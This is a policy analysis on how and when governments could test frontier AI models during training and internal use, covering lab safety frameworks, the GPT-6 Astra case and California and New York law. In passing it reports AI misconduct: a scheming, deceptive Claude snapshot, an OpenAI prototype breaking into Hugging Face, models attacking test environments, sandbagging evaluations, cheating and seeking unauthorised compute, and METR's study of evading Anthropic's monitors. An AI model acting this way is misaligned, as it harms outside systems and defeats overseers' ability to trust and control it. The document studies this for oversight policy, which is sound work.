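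Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, argue that a checkpoint's test scores are not enough to predict how it will respond to more training. They gave copies of the same checkpoint four different short, standard pieces of training and measured how each copy changed. Using these responses alongside the test scores reduced the squared error of their predictions by 39.4% across three model families. On a held-out model, the typical error fell by more than half.

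A short round of training could be a useful addition to a government test. A checkpoint that is poor at hacking but improves sharply after a little training deserves more attention than one that does not improve as much. Testers could not do this training through prompts alone, so they would need the weights or a developer willing to run it for them.

Testers might be able to follow a training run between full tests by using methods that need less computing power. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, published in April 2026, describes small programs called probes that read a model's internal state and estimate whether it will answer a question correctly. One probe, trained on an early checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 0.74 on the final checkpoint, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another type of probe fell from 0.67 to 0.56 as the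 model changed. A probe needs access to the later model, so it cannot forecast that model's performance from an early checkpoint alone.

### Prediction evaluations

A government could also test how well a developer understands its own model. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to forecast a model's capabilities internally before each training run, including how likely the model was to reach the next risk level, though it did not treat these forecasts as commitments. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes a way for a regulator to check such forecasts, called a prediction evaluation.

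In his example, a developer submits a model and its test results for approval. The regulator builds a new set of similar tests and describes them in detail to the developer, but doesn't let the developer run them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each task, then either of them runs the tests and compares the results with the predictions. If the developer does little better than chance, the regulator has reason to doubt its other safety claims. The regulator could ask for more tests, require closer monitoring, or block release or further training until the predictions improve.

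Chan's example concerns approval for release, but the method would fit training well. At one checkpoint, a regulator could ask the developer to forecast its test results at the next one, and withhold permission to continue if earlier forecasts had been poor. The developer could not run the tests in secret before forecasting, one of the difficulties Chan discusses, because the later checkpoint would not exist yet. The regulator would still have to describe the tests without giving the developer enough information to train for them.

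The regulator would also need a standard for a good forecast. If a model fails 90% of the hacking tasks, a developer that predicts failure every time will be right 90% of the time without understanding the model, so the regulator should include tasks near the limit of what the model can do. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 predicted scores with an average error of 14.6 points out of 100, given only a written description of each test and how researchers would run it. A developer with full access to its model ought to do better.

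A stronger objection is that a developer penalised for underestimating its model could overestimate it every time. Chan would have the regulator also assess the reasoning behind a forecast, or look for a pattern of overestimation. He accepts that it may be better to put the effort into running more tests, and that predictions will not distinguish careful developers from careless ones if nobody can predict results well. The evidence on reinforcement learning makes it a serious possibility that nobody can. Prediction evaluations seem most useful as a supplement, to help a regulator decide how far to trust a developer who says the rest of a run will be uneventful.

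### What can change between snapshots

Developers sometimes report tests on several snapshots of one model in its system card, the document about safety and capabilities that they publish with a release. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, Apollo Research found that an early snapshot schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, inside the company or outside. Anthropic attributed most of this to the snapshot's readiness to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. It corrected the problem later in training and reported that prompts like Apollo's did not produce similar scheming in the final model. However, it had no formal results from Apollo on the final model, so the outside check covered only the unreleased snapshot.

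A model's behavior can thus change a great deal in the last stages of training, in either direction. An early test would have given a misleading picture of the product that customers received, but it would have shown how a model inside the lab behaved, which tests of the final version alone would have missed. A government that tests checkpoints should record exactly which version it examined and test again if the result matters for a later decision.

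### Testing at fixed multiples of compute

If one test cannot show what a model will be able to do later in its training run, a government could repeat the test at intervals. The leading labs' first scaling policies did this using effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) promised tests before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any significant capability change, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a test after every fourfold increase, even in the middle of a run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* aimed for a test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The company estimated that a sixfold increase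 corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger.

Suppose a government used these intervals from 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, up to a run of 10^27 FLOP, and suppose effective compute equaled actual compute.

| Interval | Tests at (× 10^25 FLOP) | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI) | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 7 |
| Fourfold (Anthropic) | 1, 4, 16, 64 | 4 |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind) | 1, 6, 36 | 3 |

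In each case the next test would fall above 10^27, so the finished model would need another one.

The number of tests looks manageable, but spacing them by equal multiples of compute puts most of them at the beginning of the run, when the model is weakest, and leaves the longest gap near the end. A cluster ten times the size of the 100,000-chip example would do about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP a day and finish the run in 35 days. With fourfold steps, the tests would fall about 8 hours into the run and then on days 1.4, 5.6 and 22. With twofold steps, there would be four tests in the first three days.

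Anthropic allowed for delay by designing its tests to give a warning at a lower level of ability than the one it was worried about. It aimed for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. Since tests came at every fourfold increase, training could continue while evaluators worked. In the example, a clean result at 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP would cover the model up to 9.6 × 10^26, which it would reach on day 33. The next test would begin on day 22, leaving evaluators 11 days. Earlier in the run, after a clean result at 10^25, they would have only about 17 hours to complete the second test before the model passed 6 × 10^25.

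A government could skip the first tests if the lab had already built and tested a stronger model, because the new model would still be weaker at that point. Later in the run, the government would do better to schedule tests by date. The sixfold buffer may also be too small. If reasoning training improves a model about as much as a tenfold increase in compute, it could take the model past that buffer with little extra compute, unless the tests had included reasoning training.

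Partly for this reason, the labs have moved away from these schemes. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published with the April 2025 revision, explained that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI responded with automated tests that it could run more frequently. Erben and colleagues note that frequent updates also make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one. Testing at each doubling of compute works poorly for a model that improves through many small updates.

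Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) concentrates on testing how close a model is to critical capability levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, no longer organises its recommendations around the AI Safety Levels that the fourfold tests supported. The company now publishes Risk Reports, which assess its models and safeguards together, and aims to have outsiders review them. It says it cannot yet specify in advance exactly which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. The new approach can take account of much more than compute, but it gives outsiders less to check than the fourfold rule, under which anyone who knew the compute could work out when a test was due.

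*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommended setting the frequency of tests by both a fixed period and the change in effective compute. It gave one developer zero for test frequency because the developer's promise to test "on an ongoing basis, including during training" specified no interval. The recommendation is also good advice for governments, since the compute rule would catch a very fast training run and the fixed period would catch a long series of small improvements.

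### What earlier testing costs

Evaluators' time is the most obvious limit. Kumar and Manning estimate 14 to 16 new models a year above one-tenth of the largest training run. That would mean 56 to 64 tests a year if each model needed four, and 98 to 112 if each needed seven. By May 2026, CAISI had done a little over 40 in total. Testing a checkpoint also takes longer, because testers may have to fine-tune the model first.

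Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed testing in stages, starting with a simple multiple-choice test and moving to a thorough one only if the model did well. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI companies, similarly suggests in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that better automated tests and training metrics could identify worrying models before anyone pays for an expensive assessment. This would make frequent checks affordable if the cheap test was sensitive enough. For a half-trained model, testers should set a low pass mark for moving to the next stage.

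Repeated testing makes secrets harder to protect. If testers take a copy of the weights, thieves have another place to steal them from. If the developer keeps the weights and runs the tests, it sees the questions and could train on them before the next checkpoint. Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing arrangements protect evaluators particularly poorly, and discuss cryptographic and hardware methods that might let testers use a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Until such methods work at this scale, testers could run the checkpoint on a secure machine at the lab and keep part of the question set for later tests.

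Testing a half-trained model need not stop the training run, because engineers can test a saved copy while training continues. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a pause in training only if a test gave a warning and the company did not yet have the necessary protections. The developer would still have to provide chips and staff for the test, and fine-tuning at the full 1% limit four times during a $200 million run would cost $8 million. A rule that stopped every run until a government had finished its test would cost far more, since thousands of chips might sit idle for weeks, but it would assure the developer that it was not training a model it would later have to withhold.

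Testing can do harm, as the Hugging Face breach showed. An early checkpoint may not have had its safety training, and elicitation can strengthen the skills that worry testers. Testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon may leave them with a copy that is better at it than anything the lab intended to build. They should test in isolation, limit access to that copy and delete it when they no longer need it. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter isolation and monitoring would all help but would not solve the basic problem that people will struggle to confine a system far more intelligent than they are. This is a reason to start testing early in training, when the model is probably easier to contain.

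## Could a lab's own capability thresholds set off a government test?

Testing at fixed points in a training run uses up evaluators' time on models still too weak to be dangerous. A government could instead wait for signs of danger that the labs themselves have defined. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a scaling policy that names capability thresholds. If a lab had to report when a model reached one, the report could trigger a government test, even if the lab didn't plan to release the model.

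### What the policies count as dangerous

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was using its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic a July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind an April 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. All three cover biological and chemical weapons and the automation of AI research, but only two have a threshold for hacking.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
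|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | No threshold | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps a novice make a known weapon. Critical: helps an expert design a highly dangerous new one, or makes one without human help | Helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. Separately, replaces the rare experts needed to develop a new one | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add harm on a severe scale |
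| Automated AI research | High: as useful as a mid-career engineer working for every OpenAI researcher. Critical: fully automates AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Speeds up AI progress well beyond historical rates, or can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI |

A testing trigger copied from Anthropic's policy would not cover hacking, even though the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos changed the White House's approach to testing. The company says the policy covers only the catastrophic risks it gives most priority, so the omission does not mean that Anthropic neglects hacking.

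The definitions also use different baselines. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's example of a baseline for new weapons is a world with only the best models of 2023. A government that adopted all three policies would therefore test different labs' models at different levels of ability.

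The thresholds for automated research are probably the hardest to apply. Anthropic would consider its threshold crossed if it saw or expected AI progress at double the normal rate, and automation had plausibly caused much of the increase. In its example, a normal year brings a threefold increase in compute and a threefold improvement in algorithms, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

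9 × 9 = 81

Effective compute would have to grow 81-fold in a year. OpenAI's Critical level uses a comparable measure, a generational improvement achieved in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustained for several months. An official who waited for that evidence would learn of the acceleration months after it began. OpenAI also lists an earlier sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, but someone would have to decide when an agent had reached that level.

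### Which thresholds apply before release

OpenAI requires strong security for a model at the High level during development, but requires safeguards against misuse only before outsiders get access. For hacking, it also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three categories, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI can also pick a checkpoint to assess during training if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release.

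Google DeepMind promises a full assessment against its thresholds before a new model's first external release. During development, it examines checkpoints "as appropriate", with no fixed dates. Its safeguards against misuse apply only to external release, while those for automated research also cover high-risk internal uses. Neither would delay further training. However, if a model crosses a threshold, the company must secure its weights before continuing, though it can decide that its existing security is adequate. A government test attached to these thresholds would usually come shortly before release, and a model that was never released externally might never get the full assessment.

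Crossing a capability threshold does not automatically stop development at Anthropic. Once a model passes its threshold for automated AI research, the company has committed to delay if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or if its competitors have all shown strong safety measures that it does not yet match. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but has not committed to it.

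### What the labs promise to tell governments

Google DeepMind comes closest to promising to tell governments. If a model reaches a critical level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company aims to share relevant information with government authorities where that would help safety. The information could include test results and plans for reducing the risk. But the company would judge whether the risk was unmitigated, so if a model crossed a threshold and the company decided its safeguards were sufficient, it would not have to tell the government.

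In the main text of its framework, OpenAI does not promise to notify a government. Anthropic promises to share the most worrying routes to new chemical or biological weapons with policymakers, which would alert them to a threat but might not identify a model. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones, it also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days, so officials would learn of the model at the same time as the public.

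Governments already use these policies in their own rules. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice. The Code asks signatories to forecast new risk levels, which could help officials plan a test but does not trigger one.

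### Proposals for attaching a test

In its own policy, Anthropic makes the related proposal that third parties should probably oversee all relevant frontier developers. They would decide which developers had to submit risk analyses and safety arguments, and whether those arguments were good enough. If national regulators did this, Anthropic would want countries to harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. Until then, auditors or standards bodies could review the arguments under voluntary schemes. One analysis could cover many models, and smaller developers would not face unnecessary work. The proposal does not call for officials to run their own tests.

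The labs' thresholds could also complement the compute filter in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* by helping officials decide what to test for and which results should worry them. Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would keep the government's own hacking threshold.

None of these proposals uses a lab's declaration to trigger a government test. A rule that did so would need to specify how certain a lab must be before it reports, how quickly it must report, and what officials may then examine.

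### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how much depends on how certain a lab must be. Astra was already doing advanced work when the company reached its first conclusion about the model's hacking abilities. A week earlier, OpenAI had described the model and published its solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems, generated at a cost of about $2,000 each, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026).

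In early August, internal evaluations showed a large advance in hacking ability. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. It also promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations on testing the model.

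| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Days before release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level | 27 |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold | 16 |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused | 6 |
| 1 September | Named Astra its first Critical model | 2 |
| 3 September | Began to release Astra | 0 |

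A rule requiring a report as soon as a lab could not rule out that its model had crossed a threshold would have given officials 27 days before the release, one day less than the four weeks Erben and colleagues allow for preparing an evaluation in one of their examples. A rule requiring a report only once the lab was sure the model had crossed it would have given them two days.

The restart on 28 August matters more for unreleased models, because even a lab that planned no release would have a date like this, when it starts to build something stronger. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra while it raised its safety and security standards. The early trigger would have given officials three weeks to examine those standards before the large run resumed, while the late one would have brought them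 in four days after it had resumed.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed its slowdown to both Astra and the Hugging Face breach. It later said that a two-week pause in some training followed the breach. Crossing a capability threshold alone might have led to fewer restrictions.

A legal duty might have added little to the testing of Astra itself, because OpenAI announced its doubts and UK AISI tested the model before release. But a duty could have given officials a definite starting date and a right to inspect the controls on internal work that did not depend on OpenAI's goodwill. Officials could also have reached their own view on whether Astra was Critical, though OpenAI took another 25 days to decide, even with its own staff and full access to the model.

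A Critical trigger would have missed the unreleased prototype that broke into Hugging Face in July, because Astra was the first model that OpenAI put in that class. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that also took part in the attack, as High. A trigger at that level might have led officials to the prototype if OpenAI had assessed it and reported the result. OpenAI has since deactivated the prototype, according to Fortune (2026).

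### The lab as its own judge

At all three companies, insiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. An internal group at OpenAI reviews the results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. A board committee oversees their decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal governance bodies and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis. A critique titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the company's additional thresholds but objected that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

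A lab has reasons to avoid finding that its model is dangerous. After the Astra announcement, OpenAI kept many internal workloads paused until they met the new security requirements. It estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. If the same finding also triggered a government test, a lab would have one more reason to test late, put little effort into elicitation or treat a borderline result as a pass. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did any of this with Astra, and it announced its doubts even though doing so was partly against its own interests. But a company that is about to sell a model can also benefit from showing how powerful and how carefully managed it is, which gives it more to gain from candour than a lab that sells nothing.

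An honest lab can also be late to report that a model has crossed a threshold, because it finds a capability only when it tests for it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long Astra had been able to carry out such attacks before the evaluations in early August. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

A government could reduce both problems by requiring the lab to show that a model is below the threshold. Anthropic adopted a version of this in October 2024, when it replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from its thresholds. If the law required such a case, a lab could no longer avoid scrutiny by testing poorly, because poor tests would not support the case. Officials could rerun some of the tests to check. They would have to accept more false alarms, and they would need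 enough expertise to judge the lab's argument. Anthropic warns that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as a good risk assessment.

### Policies that change

The labs can rewrite their policies at any time. In its first policy, as GovAI describes it, Anthropic promised to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model past a threshold only with the stronger safeguards in place. The version of 24 February 2026 replaced this requirement with the conditional commitments described above. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

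Anthropic justified the change by arguing that total risk depends on every developer. If one lab paused while others continued with weak protections, it argued, the least careful labs would set the pace and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument against relying on one company's promise, but a weaker one against government testing, because a government can apply the same rule to every lab in its jurisdiction. Complying would then not put a lab behind its domestic competitors, although foreign competitors would remain outside the rule.

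The February rewrite mainly changed what Anthropic would do after a model crossed a threshold, so a government that had tied its tests to the thresholds themselves could have kept testing. Later edits to the thresholds would have affected those tests more directly. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In July it revised the one for automated research, clarifying that steady overall progress would not count as crossing it, even if the company estimated that AI tools had made that progress dramatically faster. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend would probably continue without speeding up. A government might still want to examine a lab that depended on AI to that extent.

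In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. But on 18 August 2026, eleven days after the announcement about Astra, the company was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Officials could copy the definitions into a regulation or a testing agreement so that a lab's edits would not affect the trigger. Anthropic publishes each new version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect, so officials can see an edit but may not have time to respond. Copied definitions would become outdated, and a government would need its own process for revising them. Still, an outdated public threshold seems better than one the lab can change by itself.

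### Tests that stop working

In OpenAI's testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's abilities exceed the test. OpenAI also worried that the training data might have included material from the test. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

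OpenAI also relied on expert-led assessments. In one, Astra built an attack that took control of the host computer when a browser opened a web file. In another, it combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. Such assessments cannot saturate as a fixed set of questions can, but they take experts' time and have no simple pass mark. If a government defined its trigger as a score on a standard test, every later model would cross it, and the government would have to keep writing harder tests. Secret questions like those in the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 reduce the risk of contamination, but a strong enough model will still get them all right.

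Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach and added tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI sees this as a sign of better alignment, but a model that recognised the trap would have produced the same result. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring.

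OpenAI recommends using methods that overcome deliberate underperformance or, if that fails, assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's possible score. To assess automated research, Google DeepMind may also use evidence from its own work, including how much its models have sped up its research. Such records are harder for a model to distort by doing badly on a test. But they exist only after staff have used the model in their work, and officials would need access to the lab's internal data.

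### Labs without thresholds

A trigger based on company policies cannot apply to a lab that has no policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia, but not Safe Superintelligence. Eight of the twelve policies set conditions for halting development, and seven address elicitation. A rule that relied on each policy's contents would therefore put the heaviest duties on the companies with the most detailed promises and give other labs a reason to promise less.

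A government threshold would avoid this. It could apply equally to Anthropic, which has no threshold for hacking, and to a lab that publishes nothing. Officials rather than the developer would decide when to change it. But, like the threshold under Executive Order 14409, it would miss a lab that did not come forward, unless the government had both the power to demand access and a separate reason to look, such as a compute report.

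The threshold could also come with a lower warning level, so that officials heard about a model before it became dangerous. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels because a model might otherwise reach a critical level between assessments. In April 2026, it added separate levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. It is uncertain how far below the threshold the warning level should be. Anthropic dropped its fixed sixfold safety buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was not mature enough for a precise figure.

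OpenAI's two levels for hacking, High and Critical, show the difficulty. The company released the first model it treated as High in February 2026 and announced its doubts about Astra in August. A government that used High as the warning level would have had about six months to prepare for a Critical model. It would also have received a report for every flagship model that OpenAI rated High in between, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Officials could ask for only a short report at the warning level and keep full tests for models well beyond the last one they examined.

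## Could testing follow internal use or a fixed schedule?

Capability thresholds leave officials and labs to argue about whether a model is dangerous enough to examine. Officials could avoid that argument by testing a model when its developer starts to use it widely inside the company. They could also visit the developer at fixed intervals and test the models they find there.

### Why internal use could trigger a test

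*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as starting when a system begins doing useful work inside the lab, which excludes tools still under construction.

The model a lab uses internally often differs from the public product built on the same weights. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and may let it read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Some employees can rewrite its standing instructions, so one of them could cause harm with it, deliberately or through carelessness. Outsiders also know much less about an internal model, because they don't have user complaints, research studies or press coverage to learn from and depend on what the company chooses to disclose.

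A test at this point would therefore examine the version with the most access and the fewest protections. It might still have missed the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face, because the breach happened during an evaluation. To cover such cases, a rule based on staff use would have to count evaluations as use.

### When does internal use become wide?

METR recommended in 2025 that labs test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Someone has to decide when that use begins, and Kwon and Casper point out that there may be no obvious moment. One team tries the model, other teams follow, staff give it more permissions, and eventually the company depends on it.

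The EU AI Act's definition of putting a system into service includes a company's own use, but the Act's exemption for research makes it harder to tie testing to internal use. A lab that uses a model to write code for its next model can plausibly call the work research, although the company also relies on the model for that work.

Kwon and Casper describe two ways regulators could set a threshold for internal use. The first considers whether the organisation relies on the model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria are closely related to risk, but regulators would mostly have to trust the lab's description of how it uses the model. The second sets a limit on inference compute, which is easier to verify but may not track risk well.

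For example, running a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP. Suppose that, under such a limit, wide use began once running the model had taken 1% as much compute as training it, about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Internal use | Tokens a day | FLOP a day | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 staff, 1 million tokens each | 10^8 | 8.1 × 10^19 | About 13 years |
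| 1,000 staff, 10 million tokens each | 10^10 | 8.1 × 10^21 | About 47 days |

The 1% figure is only an illustration, but a limit like this would separate a small trial from company-wide use. To test the model before wide use began, officials would need the developer to forecast the start date, much as it forecasts training compute for the European Commission.

The compute limit would miss a single agent with permission to change the company's security settings, which could do serious damage with very few tokens. A rule could therefore require a test when the developer expects to pass the limit, or when the developer lets the model act on sensitive systems without a person approving each step, whichever comes first.

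#### A model that keeps changing

A single test at the start of wide internal use would soon be out of date. A company has to keep a model it sells fairly stable for customers, but it can change an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a lab assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily, connects to new tools and fits into new workflows throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, even though no single change looked important. Staff can also copy one assessed model into several versions that develop separately.

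The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses this with lighter evaluations and by requiring an updated report when the earlier safety justification no longer holds. But the developer decides whether a change is big enough to matter. It also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could define internal use as low-risk. Fixed testing dates don't depend on the developer's judgment, which is one reason to combine them with an internal-use trigger.

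### What California and New York require

By August 2026, three states had enacted laws requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover internal use in nearly identical terms.

Both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so developers must publish a report on a model only when they release it. But large developers must explain in their frameworks how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review these assessments before they decide to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively".

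California's definition of catastrophic risk can apply before a model is released. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A lab that kept a dangerous model under weak security could fall within that definition without using the model.

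| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Large developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Summaries of risk from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, to an office in the Department of Financial Services |
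| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same case |
| Registration | None | Large developers, before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, renewed every two years |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff, and an anonymous reporting channel at large developers | No equivalent provisions |
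| Independent check of what developers report | None | None |

The quarterly summaries are the closest American law comes to a calendar trigger, but they do not lead to a test. Officials receive a summary of the lab's own assessment, without the underlying data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for checking it. In California, a developer can also propose another reasonable schedule in writing, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

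Neither law would require these summaries from a lab with no revenue, however large its models. If Safe Superintelligence trained a model with 10^27 operations and sold nothing, it would not have to provide quarterly summaries or a safety framework, or register in New York. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, because that duty also covers smaller frontier developers.

New York nearly avoided this gap. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment then replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue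 test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Having one standard in both states is convenient for developers, but the change removed the one definition that could have covered a wealthy lab with no products to sell.

The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation resembles New York's first version. It would cover any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Its definition of deployment includes internal use, so its safety standards and government examinations would apply inside the lab from the beginning. A secretive lab with rich investors would probably be covered, though it would have to identify itself or officials would have to find it.

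Congress could also weaken the state laws. The draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models but let them regulate models after deployment, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. If the draft became law and courts treated internal use as part of development, it could override the state provisions on internal use.

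### METR's visit to four labs

METR's exercise in early 2026 is the best evidence so far of what outsiders can learn from testing models inside labs. METR ran it on its own schedule rather than timing it to a launch. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their unreleased models and information about how staff used them.

The researchers asked whether an AI agent inside a company could start running copies of itself without permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that they divided this question into motive, opportunity and means. For motive, they looked at how agents behaved on very hard tasks. For opportunity, they examined the permissions companies gave agents and the systems that monitored them. For means, they tested whether agents had the skills to start such an operation and keep it going. David Rein of METR also spent three weeks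 inside Anthropic looking for ways a malicious version of Claude could escape the company's monitoring.

Agents often cheated when a task was too hard, which gave them a motive to seek more computing power than their users had allowed. Rein found several gaps in Anthropic's monitoring, and the company fixed one within a day. But the agents were bad at covert planning. When Rein gave Anthropic's best internal models 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for evading its monitors, the models did little better than chance at telling which would work. He expected that if a model misbehaved in this way, the company would catch it within days, or weeks at most.

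Testers could not have made most of these findings through ordinary public access to a model. The gaps were in Anthropic's systems, which supports Apollo Research's point that testers also need to examine the systems around a model. Rein's three weeks covered only one company, though, and nobody knows whether the other three would have done better.

The California and New York laws require summaries of risks from internal use, so 80,000 Hours overstates the gap when it claims that these laws and the EU's cover models only from the point of sale. But it is right that none of the three provides for an examination like METR's.

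### How often should testers come?

A developer cannot postpone a scheduled test by redefining a release, a training run or a threshold, as it could with an event-based trigger. A fixed schedule also suits an examination of the whole company. In its May 2026 *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models*, Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the administration to choose which developers to review instead of which models, reasoning that a system's abilities now come from a combination of the model, the software around it and the computing power available to it.

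Anthropic's risk reporting already partly follows a schedule. Its periodic Risk Reports include models it uses internally, so they can cover changes that no launch would reveal. A government could run its own tests after each report to check the most important claims. But Anthropic writes the reports and can change the policy that requires them.

In October 2026, the company proposed something more binding, a draft bill that it circulated in Congress. The bill would require developers to let independent evaluators review their models routinely, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The evaluators would work under the Commerce Department. If they found an imminent danger, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the evaluation, according to Mehr News Agency, citing Reuters. The department could then ask a judge to stop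 the model, but no agency could suspend its development or internal use on its own.

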